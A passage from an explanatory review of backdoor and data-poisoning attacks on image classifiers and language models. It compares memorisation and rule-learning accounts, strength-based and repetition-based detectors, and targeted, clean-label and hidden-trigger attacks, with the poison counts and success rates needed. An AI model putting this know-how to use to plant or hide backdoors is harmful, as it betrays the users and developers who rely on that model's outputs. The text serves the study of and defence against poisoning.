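
g(k) = average of f(z; S′), over examples z in Φ(S) and random training subsets S′ that contain exactly k examples from Φ(S) but not z itself

Here f(z; S′) is the margin on z of a model trained on S′, meaning the model's score for z's label minus its highest score for any other label. A doctored frog is labeled "airplane", so a positive margin means the attack has worked on that frog.

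The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose the average margin on doctored images were −4 with no poison in training and 6 with 500 poisoned images. The strength would then average 10/500 = 0.02 per image. If the margin reached 6 after 100 images and stayed there, the strength would average 0.1 over those 100 images and be zero afterwards. As a comparison, Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, whereas one more picture with grass in it changes little.

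Strength differs from memorization because S′ must leave out z. Unlike a memorization score, g(k) uses only models that were not trained on z, so it can rise only if training on other examples with the feature helps the model with z.

Khaddaj and colleagues estimated g(k) for the red square by training 100,000 models, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset. They grouped the models by how many doctored images each had trained on and averaged the margins within each group. As k increased, the average margin rose steadily on doctored images but stayed flat on clean ones.

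A random half of the dataset contains about 250 of the 500 doctored images, and almost always between 215 and 285. The curves therefore cover only the middle of the range from 0 to 500 and provide little evidence about the effect of the first few doctored images. Within that middle range, training on a frog with a red square makes models more confident that a truck with a red square is an airplane. If the models had stored 500 unrelated exceptions, the curves for doctored images would have been flat too. A nearest-neighbour memory could produce the same curves, but only if it treated pictures with red squares as close together.

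### From strength to a detector

A defender doesn't know which images contain the trigger, so can't calculate its strength directly. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels, which are linear approximations of how training data affects predictions. For each example z, they fit a weight w_z(i) for every training example i, so that

f(z; S′) ≈ sum of w_z(i) over all i in S′

The weight w_z(i) estimates how much training on example i raises the margin on z. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, if this approximation is accurate, the strength of a feature is close to

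average over z in Φ(S) of [mean w_z(i) for i with the feature − mean w_z(i) for i without it]

The strongest feature of a given size is therefore the set of images that raise one another's margins the most, compared with the effect of the remaining images. Finding the best set would take too long, so the detector starts with a random set and swaps images in and out as long as each swap improves the total. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten set sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. Images that appear often in the final sets get high scores, and the defender removes the top 10% and retrains the network.

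Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on eight other poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Four used wrong labels and four were clean-label. The attack success rates ranged from 16% to 99% without a defence and were all below 4% after filtering. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because the filter discards many clean images. In the smallest attacks, it removed 5,000 images, of which at most 750 were poisoned.

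The strongest-feature detector was the best defence in only some cases. A rival method, which assumes that poison doesn't help the model with clean data, brought the attack success rate below 1% in six of the eight settings and reduced accuracy less. It did worse on the two clean-label attacks in which the attacker only added a trigger, leaving success rates of 10% and 26%, compared with 3.6% and 3.4% for the detector. These results are what one would expect if how well each defence works depends on how well its assumption holds.

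### When the backdoor is not the strongest feature

The assumption initially failed in one of the eight settings, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, or 2,500, and the attack succeeded 96% of the time. Khaddaj and colleagues ranked the images by their estimated contribution to the trigger's strength. A random poisoned image outranked a random clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking and at least 97% in most of the other settings.

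The cause was saturation. Each model had trained on about 1,250 poisoned images, enough that a few more or fewer made no difference, so the strength was essentially zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues then trained on random subsets containing 30% of the dataset, or about 750 poisoned images each, the strength increased and the figure rose to 99%.

A model can thus learn a backdoor so well that the backdoor doesn't count as strong. Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that g must be low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply in between. But the detector measures the slope at one point, which the defender must choose without knowing how many examples are poisoned. A less successful attack isn't necessarily harder to find. In a clean-label setting where the backdoor worked on only 16% of images, the ranking was 99.9% accurate by the same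 measure.

A natural feature could also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that this feature would then make a better trigger than the attacker's, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's instead. That is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever most easily manipulates the model, but less convincing if the aim is to undo tampering. If the strongest feature were a rare dog breed, the defence could delete the pictures of that breed, and the model would get worse at recognizing it while keeping the backdoor.

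### Whether a feature has to be a rule

A network doesn't necessarily learn a trigger as a rule, even if the trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues count any function from inputs to 0 or 1 as a feature, so both "contains a red square" and "is one of these 500 photographs" qualify. They acknowledge that one would want to restrict the definition to some class of valid features. The indistinguishability claim is also about datasets, and the same dataset can be used to train a network that generalizes or to fill a lookup table. The behaviour of trained models is better evidence for a rule, because hats work as triggers on new pictures and training on doctored images raises the margin on other doctored images.

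The two views can overlap, as with the rare dog breed. When a training set has only one picture of a breed, that picture is one of Feldman's singletons. It is worth memorizing because it helps the model recognize other dogs of that breed. It can therefore have a high memorization score and also support a strong feature.

Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, derive an equation that connects the two effects. They study models that are linear in a fixed set of features and fit their training data exactly. Let S(z) be the change in the model's output on input z when the training example z₁ is added to the training set. Then

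S(z) = F(z, z₁) × S(z₁)

The term S(z₁) is the example's self-influence. The factor F(z, z₁) measures how closely the two inputs align in the model's feature space, excluding what the other training examples already cover, and it equals 1 when z is z₁. Suppose z₁ is a picture of a cat against an unusual background, and training on it raises the model's output on that picture by 0.8. If a different picture with the same background has an alignment of 0.25 with z₁, the model's output on the second picture rises by 0.2.

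Bombari and Mondelli prove that, in two standard models of wide networks, the alignment between inputs that share only the background settles near a positive constant. In those models, memorizing one picture necessarily affects predictions for others with the same background. The backgrounds in their analysis vary between pictures and are unrelated to the label, so the result describes the effect of a single example, not the combined effect of 500 examples with the same trigger.

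*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) gives a simple case in which one model learns a rule for some examples and memorizes others. The model first learns to rely on a feature that usually goes with the right label. It then memorizes the examples where that feature predicts the wrong label, using random details specific to each one. A backdoored network could likewise apply a rule to most of the poisoned images and memorize the few that the rule doesn't fit.

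Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, found signs of both a shared feature and memorization in the same images. They added a fixed pattern to a few correctly labelled training images from one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They counted the test images on which the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was random noise spread over the whole image, one to three training images with the pattern were enough to increase this count significantly. Small, localized patterns generally had less effect. A rise of 0.1 is much less than a backdoor needs. Accuracy on test images with the pattern fell noticeably further only when around 10 to 100 training images had it.

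The effect also appeared with natural features. Yang and colleagues used photographs labelled with both an object and a setting, such as autumn or water. They removed one setting from the training data and put it back only in pictures of a single class. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures were enough to significantly change how often models assigned that class to other objects in the same setting.

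Yang and colleagues then ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given image was in its training set. When only a few training images had the artificial pattern, the attack was generally more accurate on those images than on others. The models had learned something that carried over to new images, but they also retained evidence of the particular images they learned it from. Yang and colleagues call this "partial memorization".

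## The view that the trigger is memorized but the sample is not

Yang and colleagues' networks learned a pattern from a few images and also retained evidence of the images themselves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* that a backdoored language model memorizes the trigger together with the attacker's label, but need not memorize any of the sentences that contained it. On this view, a backdoor is a kind of memory, as in the exception view, but of something that many poisoned samples share.

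### Samples and elements

A language model has memorized a sample if, for example, it can complete a name and address from a training document when given the opening words. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a classifier trained on film reviews that an attacker has labelled positive after inserting the nonsense word "tf". The classifier links "tf" to the positive label, whatever the rest of the review contains.

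Wang and colleagues call "tf" an element, which they define as a node in a sentence's syntax tree with the actual words filled in. In "I like Hawaii, which is a wonderful island", the word "Hawaii" is an element, and so are the clause "which is a wonderful island" and the grammatical pattern of the whole sentence. They also count writing style as an element, treating it as a combination of word choice and structure.

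Poisoned samples can each be rare even when the trigger they share is common. Feldman's theory concerns samples in the long tail, but *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) describes a backdoor whose trigger is at the head of the distribution. The attacker adds a quotation mark to 10% of the training samples with one label. The sentences may all be different, but the quotation mark becomes one of the features most strongly associated with that label, and the model relies on it.

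### β-memorization

Wang and colleagues define the strength of this kind of memory with a number β. Slightly tidied, the definition is that a model M has β-memorization on element e and target label t if

P[M(x ⊕ e) = t] ≥ β, for every input x that lacks e and that M does not already label t

Here x ⊕ e is the input x after someone adds the element e, for instance by inserting a word or by rewriting the sentence in a given structure or style.

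Suppose a classifier labels "The plot is dull" negative. Adding the element "tq" might give "The plot tq is dull", which the classifier labels positive. If 950 out of 1,000 such sentences switch to positive, the attack success rate is 0.95. But β can be much lower, because the definition requires the inequality to hold for every x. A single sentence that switches only 20% of the time would limit β to 0.2. The definition also doesn't specify what is random. If the probability is taken over sentences, β is almost the same as the attack success rate.

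Unlike the memorization score, β does not compare the model with one trained without the poison. A model can therefore have β-memorization on an element that no attacker planted. For example, adding "superb" might make a model classify most short negative reviews as positive, because it has learned what the word means. Subtracting the attack success rate of a model trained without the poison would bring the definition closer to Feldman's.

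Wang and colleagues report the figures needed for this subtraction. They trained the language model BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The table gives attack success rates for models trained on the poisoned data, on the data left after their own defence had filtered it, and on the data with exactly the poisoned samples removed.

| Trigger | Poisoned data | After the defence | All poison removed |
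|---|---|---|---|
| The word "tq" | 100% | 12% | 11% |
| The sentence "I watch this 3D movie" | 100% | 13% | 12% |
| A rare sentence structure | 90% | 36% | 30% |
| The style of the Bible | 80% | 22% | 28% |

The poison accounts for 89 percentage points of the attack's success with the "tq" trigger, but only 60 with the sentence-structure trigger and 52 with the style trigger. Some of the remaining success probably comes from rewriting the sentences to add the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* also finds that structural triggers often change the output of clean models, and suggests that the paraphrasing may corrupt the original sentences.

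### The duplication argument

Earlier research found that language models are more likely to memorize a passage if it appears many times in the training data. Wang and colleagues make a parallel claim about elements, that a model memorizes an element because it recurs across different samples. They define the duplication frequency of e as

Q(e) = N_e / |D|

where N_e is the number of training samples that contain e, and |D| is the size of the training set.

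Their theorem links duplication to the model's error on new triggered inputs. The proof treats the N_e poisoned samples as independent random draws from all possible inputs containing the trigger, each with the label t. Let R be the model's error rate on new triggered inputs, where an error means any output other than t, and let R̂ be its error rate on the poisoned training samples. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the training samples are misleadingly easy:

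P[R − R̂ ≥ ε] ≤ exp(−2 N_e ε²)

Training chooses a model after seeing the data, so the proof must cover every model it could have chosen. If there are d of them, the right-hand side grows by a factor of d. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R < R̂ + √[(log d + log(1/δ)) / (2 N_e)]

With 1,000 possible models and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.45 for 25 poisoned samples and 0.09 for 625. So if the model fits all 625, its attack success rate should exceed 91%.

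The theorem only limits how high the error can be, so it does not show that a successful attack must duplicate its trigger, as Wang and colleagues infer. With one poisoned sample, the limit is above 100%, so the theorem is consistent with any error rate, including zero. One poisoned point was enough to make the two-dimensional linear classifier described earlier misclassify every triggered negative.

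The bound is also far too loose for real networks. BERT has about 110 million parameters. If each can take any 32-bit value, log d is about 2.4 billion, and the bound falls below 100% only with more than 1.2 billion poisoned samples, while the SST-2 training set has 6,920 sentences.

The theorem refers to duplication frequency, but its proof uses only the count N_e. Adding a million clean sentences would lower Q(e) and leave the bound unchanged. This helps the argument, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data.

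The proof would apply equally to photographs of airplanes labelled "airplane", so it is not specific to memory either. Like Manoj and Blum, Wang and colleagues count transfer to new inputs as memorization.

Repetition can't be sufficient either, because "the" appears in most reviews and doesn't determine their label. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that every sample with the element has the label t. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* uses a score that takes account of both repetition and label:

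z(e) = (p̂ − p) / √[p(1 − p) / n]

Here n is the number of samples containing e, p̂ is the share of them with label t, and p is the share of the whole training set with label t. Suppose half of all reviews are positive. If "tq" appears in 100 reviews, all of them positive, its score is 10. If "the" appears in 4,000 reviews and 51% are positive, its score is about 1.3.

### What happens when the poison is added or removed

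Wang and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with 1, 5, 25, 125 or 625 poisoned samples. For both the word trigger and the sentence trigger, the attack success rate rose with the number of poisoned samples but stayed below 50% with 25 or fewer. In a separate test of the word trigger, poisoning 0.85% of the data, or about 59 samples, gave a success rate of 89%, and poisoning 5% gave 100%. Wang and colleagues elsewhere describe attacks that poison less than 1% of the data as having low success, which is hard to reconcile with the 89%. Each additional poisoned sample also repeats the trigger, so these experiments can't separate the effect of repeating the trigger from the effect of adding more poison.

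Their defence, Bad Memorization Cleanser, looks for repeated elements in four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. List every element that appears in more than 0.5% of the samples. On SST-2, this reduces 15,104 distinct words to 368 candidates.
3. Add each candidate to training samples that lack it. If at least 85% of them change to the same label, treat the candidate as a trigger.
4. Delete every sample that contains a trigger, and retrain.

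Wang and colleagues tested the defence on SST-2, a collection of offensive and inoffensive posts, and news articles sorted by topic, with the four triggers in the table. The average attack success rate fell from 93% to 11%, close to the 10% for models trained after removing all the poisoned examples and nothing else. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than one percentage point on average. They also tested Alpaca, a language model that follows instructions, after poisoning 1% of its training data so that it would write negatively about Joe Biden. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 44.5% to zero.

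These results show that the defence finds the poison, but any account of backdoors would predict that deleting the poison removes the backdoor. A more direct test would keep the mislabelled reviews and delete only the word "tq" from them. If the backdoor then disappeared, that word would be responsible for it.

Two other results are better evidence that individual samples don't matter. A clean-label version of the word attack, which gave the model no wrong labels to store as exceptions, still succeeded 96% of the time. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* describes an experiment in which a filter removed about 92% of the samples carrying a structural trigger from a set of news articles. More than 1,500 remained, and the attack success rate after retraining was almost unchanged at 99.5%. The model evidently didn't need the deleted samples, but it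 may have memorized some of the remaining ones. Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

The defence also flagged three common insults in the collection of offensive posts, though no attacker had planted them. Wang and colleagues call them natural backdoors, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) similarly attributes natural backdoors in models of computer code to tokens that appear unusually often with one label. Deleting the posts with these insults left clean accuracy at 90%, compared with 94% when only the poison was removed, a larger loss than Wang and colleagues suggest. An insult is a legitimate reason to label a post offensive, but β-memorization doesn't distinguish it from a planted trigger.

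### Backdoors without a repeated trigger

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, built a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the poisoned training examples. They wanted a sentiment classifier to label as positive any sentence that mentions a James Bond film. They started with negative sentences about the film, labelled them positive, and replaced words one at a time until no part of the film's title remained. At each step, they used gradients to choose a replacement that would preserve the effect on the trained model. One resulting example was "J flows brilliant is great".

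When the training data included 50 poison sentences without the film's title, the classifier labelled 49% of negative sentences about the film positive. With 50 poison sentences that contained the title, that figure rose to 100%. Repeating the trigger therefore made the attack much stronger but wasn't strictly necessary. The poison may still have relied on some other repeated element, since the three examples that Wallace and colleagues print all contain a stray "j". If so, the model learned from that element and applied what it learned to the title.

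A network can pick out an element of an image from a single training sample. Yang and colleagues describe a face classifier whose training set included one picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then assigned a higher probability to the label "Tony Blair" for any picture with a pink background. This was only a shift in probability, as in their own experiments.

### Whether this is just a one-feature rule

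*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) borrows a distinction from psychology. A rule-based learner uses as few features as it needs, while an exemplar-based learner compares a new case with stored cases on all of their features.

In the test, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep". The learner sees a green diamond, a purple diamond and a purple circle, and must then name a green circle. A learner using the colour rule answers "dax". An exemplar learner has evidence for both names, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep.

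By this standard, a model with a high β behaves as if it had a one-feature rule, since the trigger determines the label whatever else the sentence contains. The trigger is memorized only in the sense that its link to the label is arbitrary. Nothing about "tq" makes it positive, so the model has to retain that pairing from training. People learn vocabulary in much the same way, by memorizing what a word means and then using it in sentences they have never heard.

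An ordinary attack success rate doesn't show whether the model ignores the rest of the sentence, because the attacker usually puts the trigger in every kind of sentence. For an equivalent of the green-circle test, a researcher could train the model with "tq" only in reviews of comedies, include correctly labelled negative reviews of both comedies and horror films, and then test it on negative horror reviews with "tq" added. The trigger would work fully on those reviews if the model had learned a rule, but less well if it relied on similar stored reviews.

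Research outside backdoors gives mixed predictions for such a test. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks tend to generalize by exemplar. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) found that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, generalize by rule from training data and by exemplar from examples in the prompt. The second result favours a rule for backdoors, since the network learns them in training.

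Studies of backdoored models' internals support the idea that these models store something specific to the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method for ranking every token in a model's vocabulary by how unusually strongly fine-tuning's weight changes act on it. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values still left an attack success rate of 97%, so this trace isn't the whole mechanism.

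The response to the trigger can rely on abilities that the model already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger changes the language of the output. They compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally, and found that three to six were the same, depending on the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one model from the same family, the trigger's signal stays separate from normal language processing until late in the network. These findings are compatible if the model recognizes the trigger separately and then uses its existing ability to write French.

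### Altered triggers and triggers based on meaning

The element view explains why a trigger can work in almost any sentence and still depend on the trigger's exact form. What it predicts for altered triggers depends on which element the model memorized, and the poisoned data doesn't show which one that was, as with the red square. After training on "I watch this 3D movie", a model that memorized "3D" would respond to that word alone, while one that memorized the full sentence would not. In either case, a paraphrase that shares neither words nor structure with the original should fail. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* considers it plausible that near-variants of a trigger also work, and later experiments with altered triggers test this. The trigger's position seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained with the trigger at the end of a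 text also responds to it at the beginning.

A trigger can also be spread over several elements. *BITE* (2022) describes an attack that gradually strengthens the correlation between the target label and a series of single words. The attack fits this view if a model can memorize several elements at once.

Triggers based on meaning are harder for this view to explain. Suppose the trigger is any question about an event that hasn't happened yet. Two such questions may share no distinctive word or structure, so if the view is right, ordinary poisoning should fail. Wang and colleagues similarly claim that triggers that change with each input are too abstract for a model to memorize unless the attacker controls training. Their own style trigger already casts doubt on this claim, because two sentences in the style of the Bible need not share any particular word, yet the attack succeeded 72–84% of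 the time. Some researchers have tried to plant triggers based on meaning in language models through poisoning. If this works, defenders of the view could count meaning as another kind of element, but an element would then be hard to distinguish from a feature in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense.

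## Targeted instance poisoning and trigger backdoors compared

Targeted instance poisoning uses no trigger and gives the network a single exception to learn. If a backdoor is a memorized exception, it should resemble this kind of poisoning. Comparing the two shows what a shared trigger adds. Most experiments that allow this comparison date from 2017 to 2022 and used image models that are small by current standards.

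### One photograph or a pair of sunglasses

The simplest targeted attack adds mislabelled copies of the target to the training set. The simplest trigger backdoor puts a fixed pattern, like the red square, on many different images. Gu and colleagues introduced this method in *BadNets* (2017).

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried both kinds of attack on the same face recognition system, which learned to identify 1,283 people from about 600,000 images. In their instance-key attack, the key to the backdoor is a single photograph of one person. They made five copies of it, added slight random noise to each, and labelled them all as someone else. In their pattern-key attacks, the key is a pattern such as a pair of sunglasses. They added it to photographs of many people and labelled them all as the target person.

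With an instance key, five poisoned copies of a photograph were enough to make the system give the attacker's label to the original and to 20 new noisy copies of it in all ten trials. Pattern triggers required more poisoned photographs. With purple sunglasses, 57 produced a success rate of about 90%. With a random pattern blended over the whole picture, 115 produced 97%. When the attacker blended large black-framed glasses only faintly into the training photographs, 57 produced a success rate of 7%, while 577 produced over 90%.

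The test for the instance key was also much easier. Chen and colleagues tested noisy copies of the key photograph, but not other photographs of the same person. The noise changed each colour value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a nearest-neighbour classifier that stored the five copies would also have passed. The sunglasses had to work on faces that had nothing else in common with the poisoned ones.

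Real glasses worked as a trigger on new people, but the results were less even. Chen and colleagues photographed five people wearing them, added the photographs of four to the poisoned data along with digitally edited images, and tested the system on the fifth. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate on two of the five. For the other three, the rate stayed below 100% even with 200 images.

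The difference in poison count also depends on the network. Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, which was already trained on clean faces, retraining only its last layer. The instance key still needed five copies. The random pattern needed only 11 poisoned images to reach nearly 100% success, while a Hello Kitty pattern needed 1,154 to reach 93%. This is likely because VGG-Face's existing features responded strongly to the random pattern and weakly to Hello Kitty.

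### Three images against 300

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) measured both attacks on a dataset of 3 million captioned images. They trained contrastive image-text models, which use one network to turn images into vectors and another to turn captions into vectors. Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

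To attack one photograph, Carlini and Terzis added several copies of it with different captions, all mentioning the same wrong label, such as "basketball". The captions had to vary because the model can fit a mismatched pair by moving either the image's vector or the caption's, and moving one image's vector is simpler than moving those of many captions. For the backdoor, they used different images and put the same small checkerboard patch on each.

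With three poisoned images, 40% of 32 attacks gave their target photograph the chosen label out of 1,000 possible labels. The patch reached a 50% success rate with 300 poisoned images. The hundredfold ratio is only approximate, because each targeted attack had to work on one photograph, while the patch had to work on images in general. Carlini and Terzis also tried only three poison counts for the patch, so somewhat fewer than 300 might have matched the 40%.

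Targeting one image takes fewer poisoned examples than planting a trigger backdoor because the poisoned samples and the test input are the same image. Every poisoned pair pushes that image's vector in roughly the same direction. In a trigger backdoor, the patched images all have different content, so the model can fit any one of them through that content without learning anything about the patch. The patch stands out only across many images, as the one feature they share. At test time, it must also outweigh everything else in a new image.

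An experiment with the position of the patch supports this explanation. Carlini and Terzis measured how much more similar the vectors of two images became when both had the patch. With 75 poisoned images, the increase was clear when the patch was always in the upper left corner but close to zero when its position was random. Above 300 poisoned images, random placement became the more effective method, and the patch then worked wherever it appeared. Varying the poisoned samples made the trigger harder to learn at first, but more general once learned.

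With 300 poisoned images, the average similarity between two patched images was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary images. The model had moved unrelated images close together because they shared a patch. A nearest-neighbour account of backdoors needs a distance measure that puts patched images close together, and here the model learned one from the poison.

The same 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in a training set of 50,000 images and in one of 3 million. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger language models. Differentially private training limits the effect of any one example, so it protects better against three poisoned images than against 300.

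### Targets that never enter the training set

An attacker who can't choose labels can't add the target to the training data with a wrong label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) addressed this with feature collision in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. To make a network label a particular airplane "frog", the attacker slightly alters a picture of a frog so that the network's internal features for it nearly match those of the airplane. The picture still looks like a frog to people, so a human annotator correctly labels it "frog". Training on it teaches the network to associate features like the airplane's with frogs.

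Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only its last layer. For each of 1,099 target images, one poisoned training image was enough to make the network misclassify the target. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit any of them, including the poison. Fitting the poison rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average, which put the target on the wrong side.

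When training updated every layer, a single poisoned image did not make the network misclassify the target airplane. Training changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog's features matched those of other frogs again, while the airplane's features stayed among those of other airplanes. The network could therefore fit the poisoned image without learning an exception for the target.

Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images made from different originals, each with a faint overlay of the target. When the poisoned images were dogs and the target was a bird, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. The network had more difficulty separating the target from 50 varied images than from one, and training moved the target's features into the wrong class along with the poison. Atypical targets were easier to attack. The success rate was 70% for the 50 correctly classified airplanes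 with the lowest confidence, compared with 53% for random targets.

Gradient matching works on the training process instead of on the features. The gradient of an example tells the training algorithm how to change each weight to fit that example better. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, altered correctly labelled images so that

gradient for the target with the wrong label ≈ average gradient for the poisoned images with their correct labels

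Geiping and colleagues altered 500 CIFAR-10 images so that each training step on them would change the network much as a mislabelled copy of the target would. If an attacker could alter the images without limit, the best poison would be the target itself, but they changed no colour value by more than 16 out of 255. Networks trained from scratch on the poisoned dataset misclassified the target as intended 90% of the time.

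Most of those 500 images may be unnecessary. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest subset that would still make a gradient-matching attack succeed. It contained about 8% of the poison, or 40 of the 500 images. Yang et al. explain that small alterations can bring the gradients of only a few images close enough to the target's gradient.

In these clean-label attacks, the poisoned frogs have the right label, and the network never trains on the exception, the airplane. The airplane therefore has no memorization score, and the attack works entirely through the influence of other images. This is already a form of transfer to a new input, though the attacker designed the poison around that one input.

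### Several targets at once

A trigger backdoor changes the labels of thousands of possible inputs. If it were a collection of separate exceptions, an attacker should get a similar result by targeting many images individually. Geiping and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with randomly chosen targets. With 500 poisoned images in total, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four. With 500 poisoned images per target, the rate still fell to 65% for four targets and 31% for six. They attribute this to the targets having little in common.

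Related targets are easier to combine. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) found that the same method was 86% more effective when the targets came from a single group of similar images.

A shared trigger helps much more. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used gradient matching to plant a backdoor whose trigger, a small colourful patch, appears in no training image. They added the patch to many images from one class and calculated the average gradient for training the network to label them as the target class. They then altered correctly labelled images from the target class so that their gradient matched it. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the patch made the network classify 85% of new images from the first class as the target class, compared with 25% when 50 images were poisoned.

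Souri and colleagues used the same dataset, network type, poison count and limit on alterations as the main single-target experiment in *Witches' Brew*. Five hundred poisoned images could change the label of one photograph 90% of the time, of a whole class of patched photographs 85% of the time, and of four unrelated photographs only 36% of the time. This is good evidence that the network can change its response to all patched images together, rather than treating each as a separate exception. The comparison isn't exact, because Souri and colleagues also chose which images to poison and periodically retrained their own model while preparing the poison. These two additions raised the success rate by more than 250%.

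The hidden trigger also complicates the view that a model memorizes a repeated element. Wallace and colleagues had already shown, using poisoned sentences about James Bond, that the trigger need not appear in the training data. In the image attack, the poisoned samples share an effect on the network's weights, and that effect need not correspond to any pattern a person would recognize.

### Groups, concepts and watermarks

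Subpopulation poisoning lies between targeted instance poisoning and trigger backdoors. The attacker wants the model to misclassify a group of similar inputs, without changing any of them at test time. The group might be faces that share certain characteristics, or images that a network represents in similar ways. The attacker adds mislabelled members of the group to the training data, without knowing which other members the model will later be given. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes the target as a distribution instead of a set of isolated points.

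With 126 poisoned examples, Jagielski and colleagues produced an error rate of 74% on one CIFAR-10 subpopulation, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. In a dataset of faces, 29 examples increased the error on one subpopulation by 50%. These attacks transfer to new inputs, but they don't require the model to learn a rule, since a few stored exceptions spread across the group can be enough. The researchers also prove that models that make local decisions, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, are inherently vulnerable to these attacks.

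A more recent attack, described in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), uses a concept to define the group. The attacker selects photographs that contain the concept and gives them the target label, without editing the images. The model should then give that label to any new photograph containing the concept. This amounts to subpopulation poisoning if the concept occurs in only one kind of picture, but the concept acts as a trigger if it occurs in many kinds, as hats might.

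Ownership watermarks have no shared pattern. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi et al., 2018) proposed that a model's owner also train it on a small set of abstract images with randomly chosen labels. The owner can later check whether a suspected copy gives the same labels. With 100 images and ten classes, an unrelated model would match about ten labels by chance, while a copy should match nearly all of them. As with ImageNet pictures given random labels, the network has to store each pairing. Transfer can't be defined here, because a new abstract image has no correct watermark label.

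Watermarks show that networks can store many unrelated exceptions if they train on the mislabelled images directly. Geiping and colleagues probably had trouble with as few as four targets because they had to teach the exceptions indirectly, through slightly altered images with correct labels.

For each attack in the table except the watermark, the poisoned samples usually share a label. The counts show only rough magnitudes because the datasets differ in size and the attacks differ in success rate.

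| Attack | What varies across poisoned samples | What stays fixed | What it transfers to | Typical poison count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copies of one target | Noise or captions | The target image | Near-copies | 3–5 |
| Feature collision | The original images | Similarity to the target's features | The target and some other views of it | 1–5 if only the last layer trains, about 50 otherwise |
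| Gradient matching | The original images and the alterations | The combined effect on the weights | The target | 500, of which perhaps 40 matter |
| Subpopulation poisoning | Individual members of the group | Membership of the group | Unseen members | 29–126 |
| Hidden trigger | The original images and the alterations | The combined effect on the weights | New images from one class, with the trigger | 50–500 |
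| Fixed pattern | Everything except the pattern | The pattern | Most inputs with the pattern | 50–600 |
| Ownership watermark | The images and their labels | Nothing | Nothing | About 100 |

### Whether targeted poisoning spreads

Jagielski and colleagues state that targeted attacks don't generalize to new points. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of cars on a turntable, taken every three or four degrees. The attack was meant to make the network label a particular car "frog". It used a form of feature collision in which the features of five poisoned images surround those of the target. Only the network's last layer was retrained on the poisoned data.

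When Aghakhani and colleagues designed the poison around a single view of the car, the attack succeeded on about 33% of the views they hadn't used. When they used five views spaced evenly around the car, still with only five poisoned images, the success rate rose to about 50%. They included only cars that the unpoisoned models classified correctly more than 90% of the time, so ordinary mistakes can explain only a small part of the attack's success. Targeted poisoning can therefore spread from one photograph to others of the same object, and it spreads further when the attacker designs the poison around several views.

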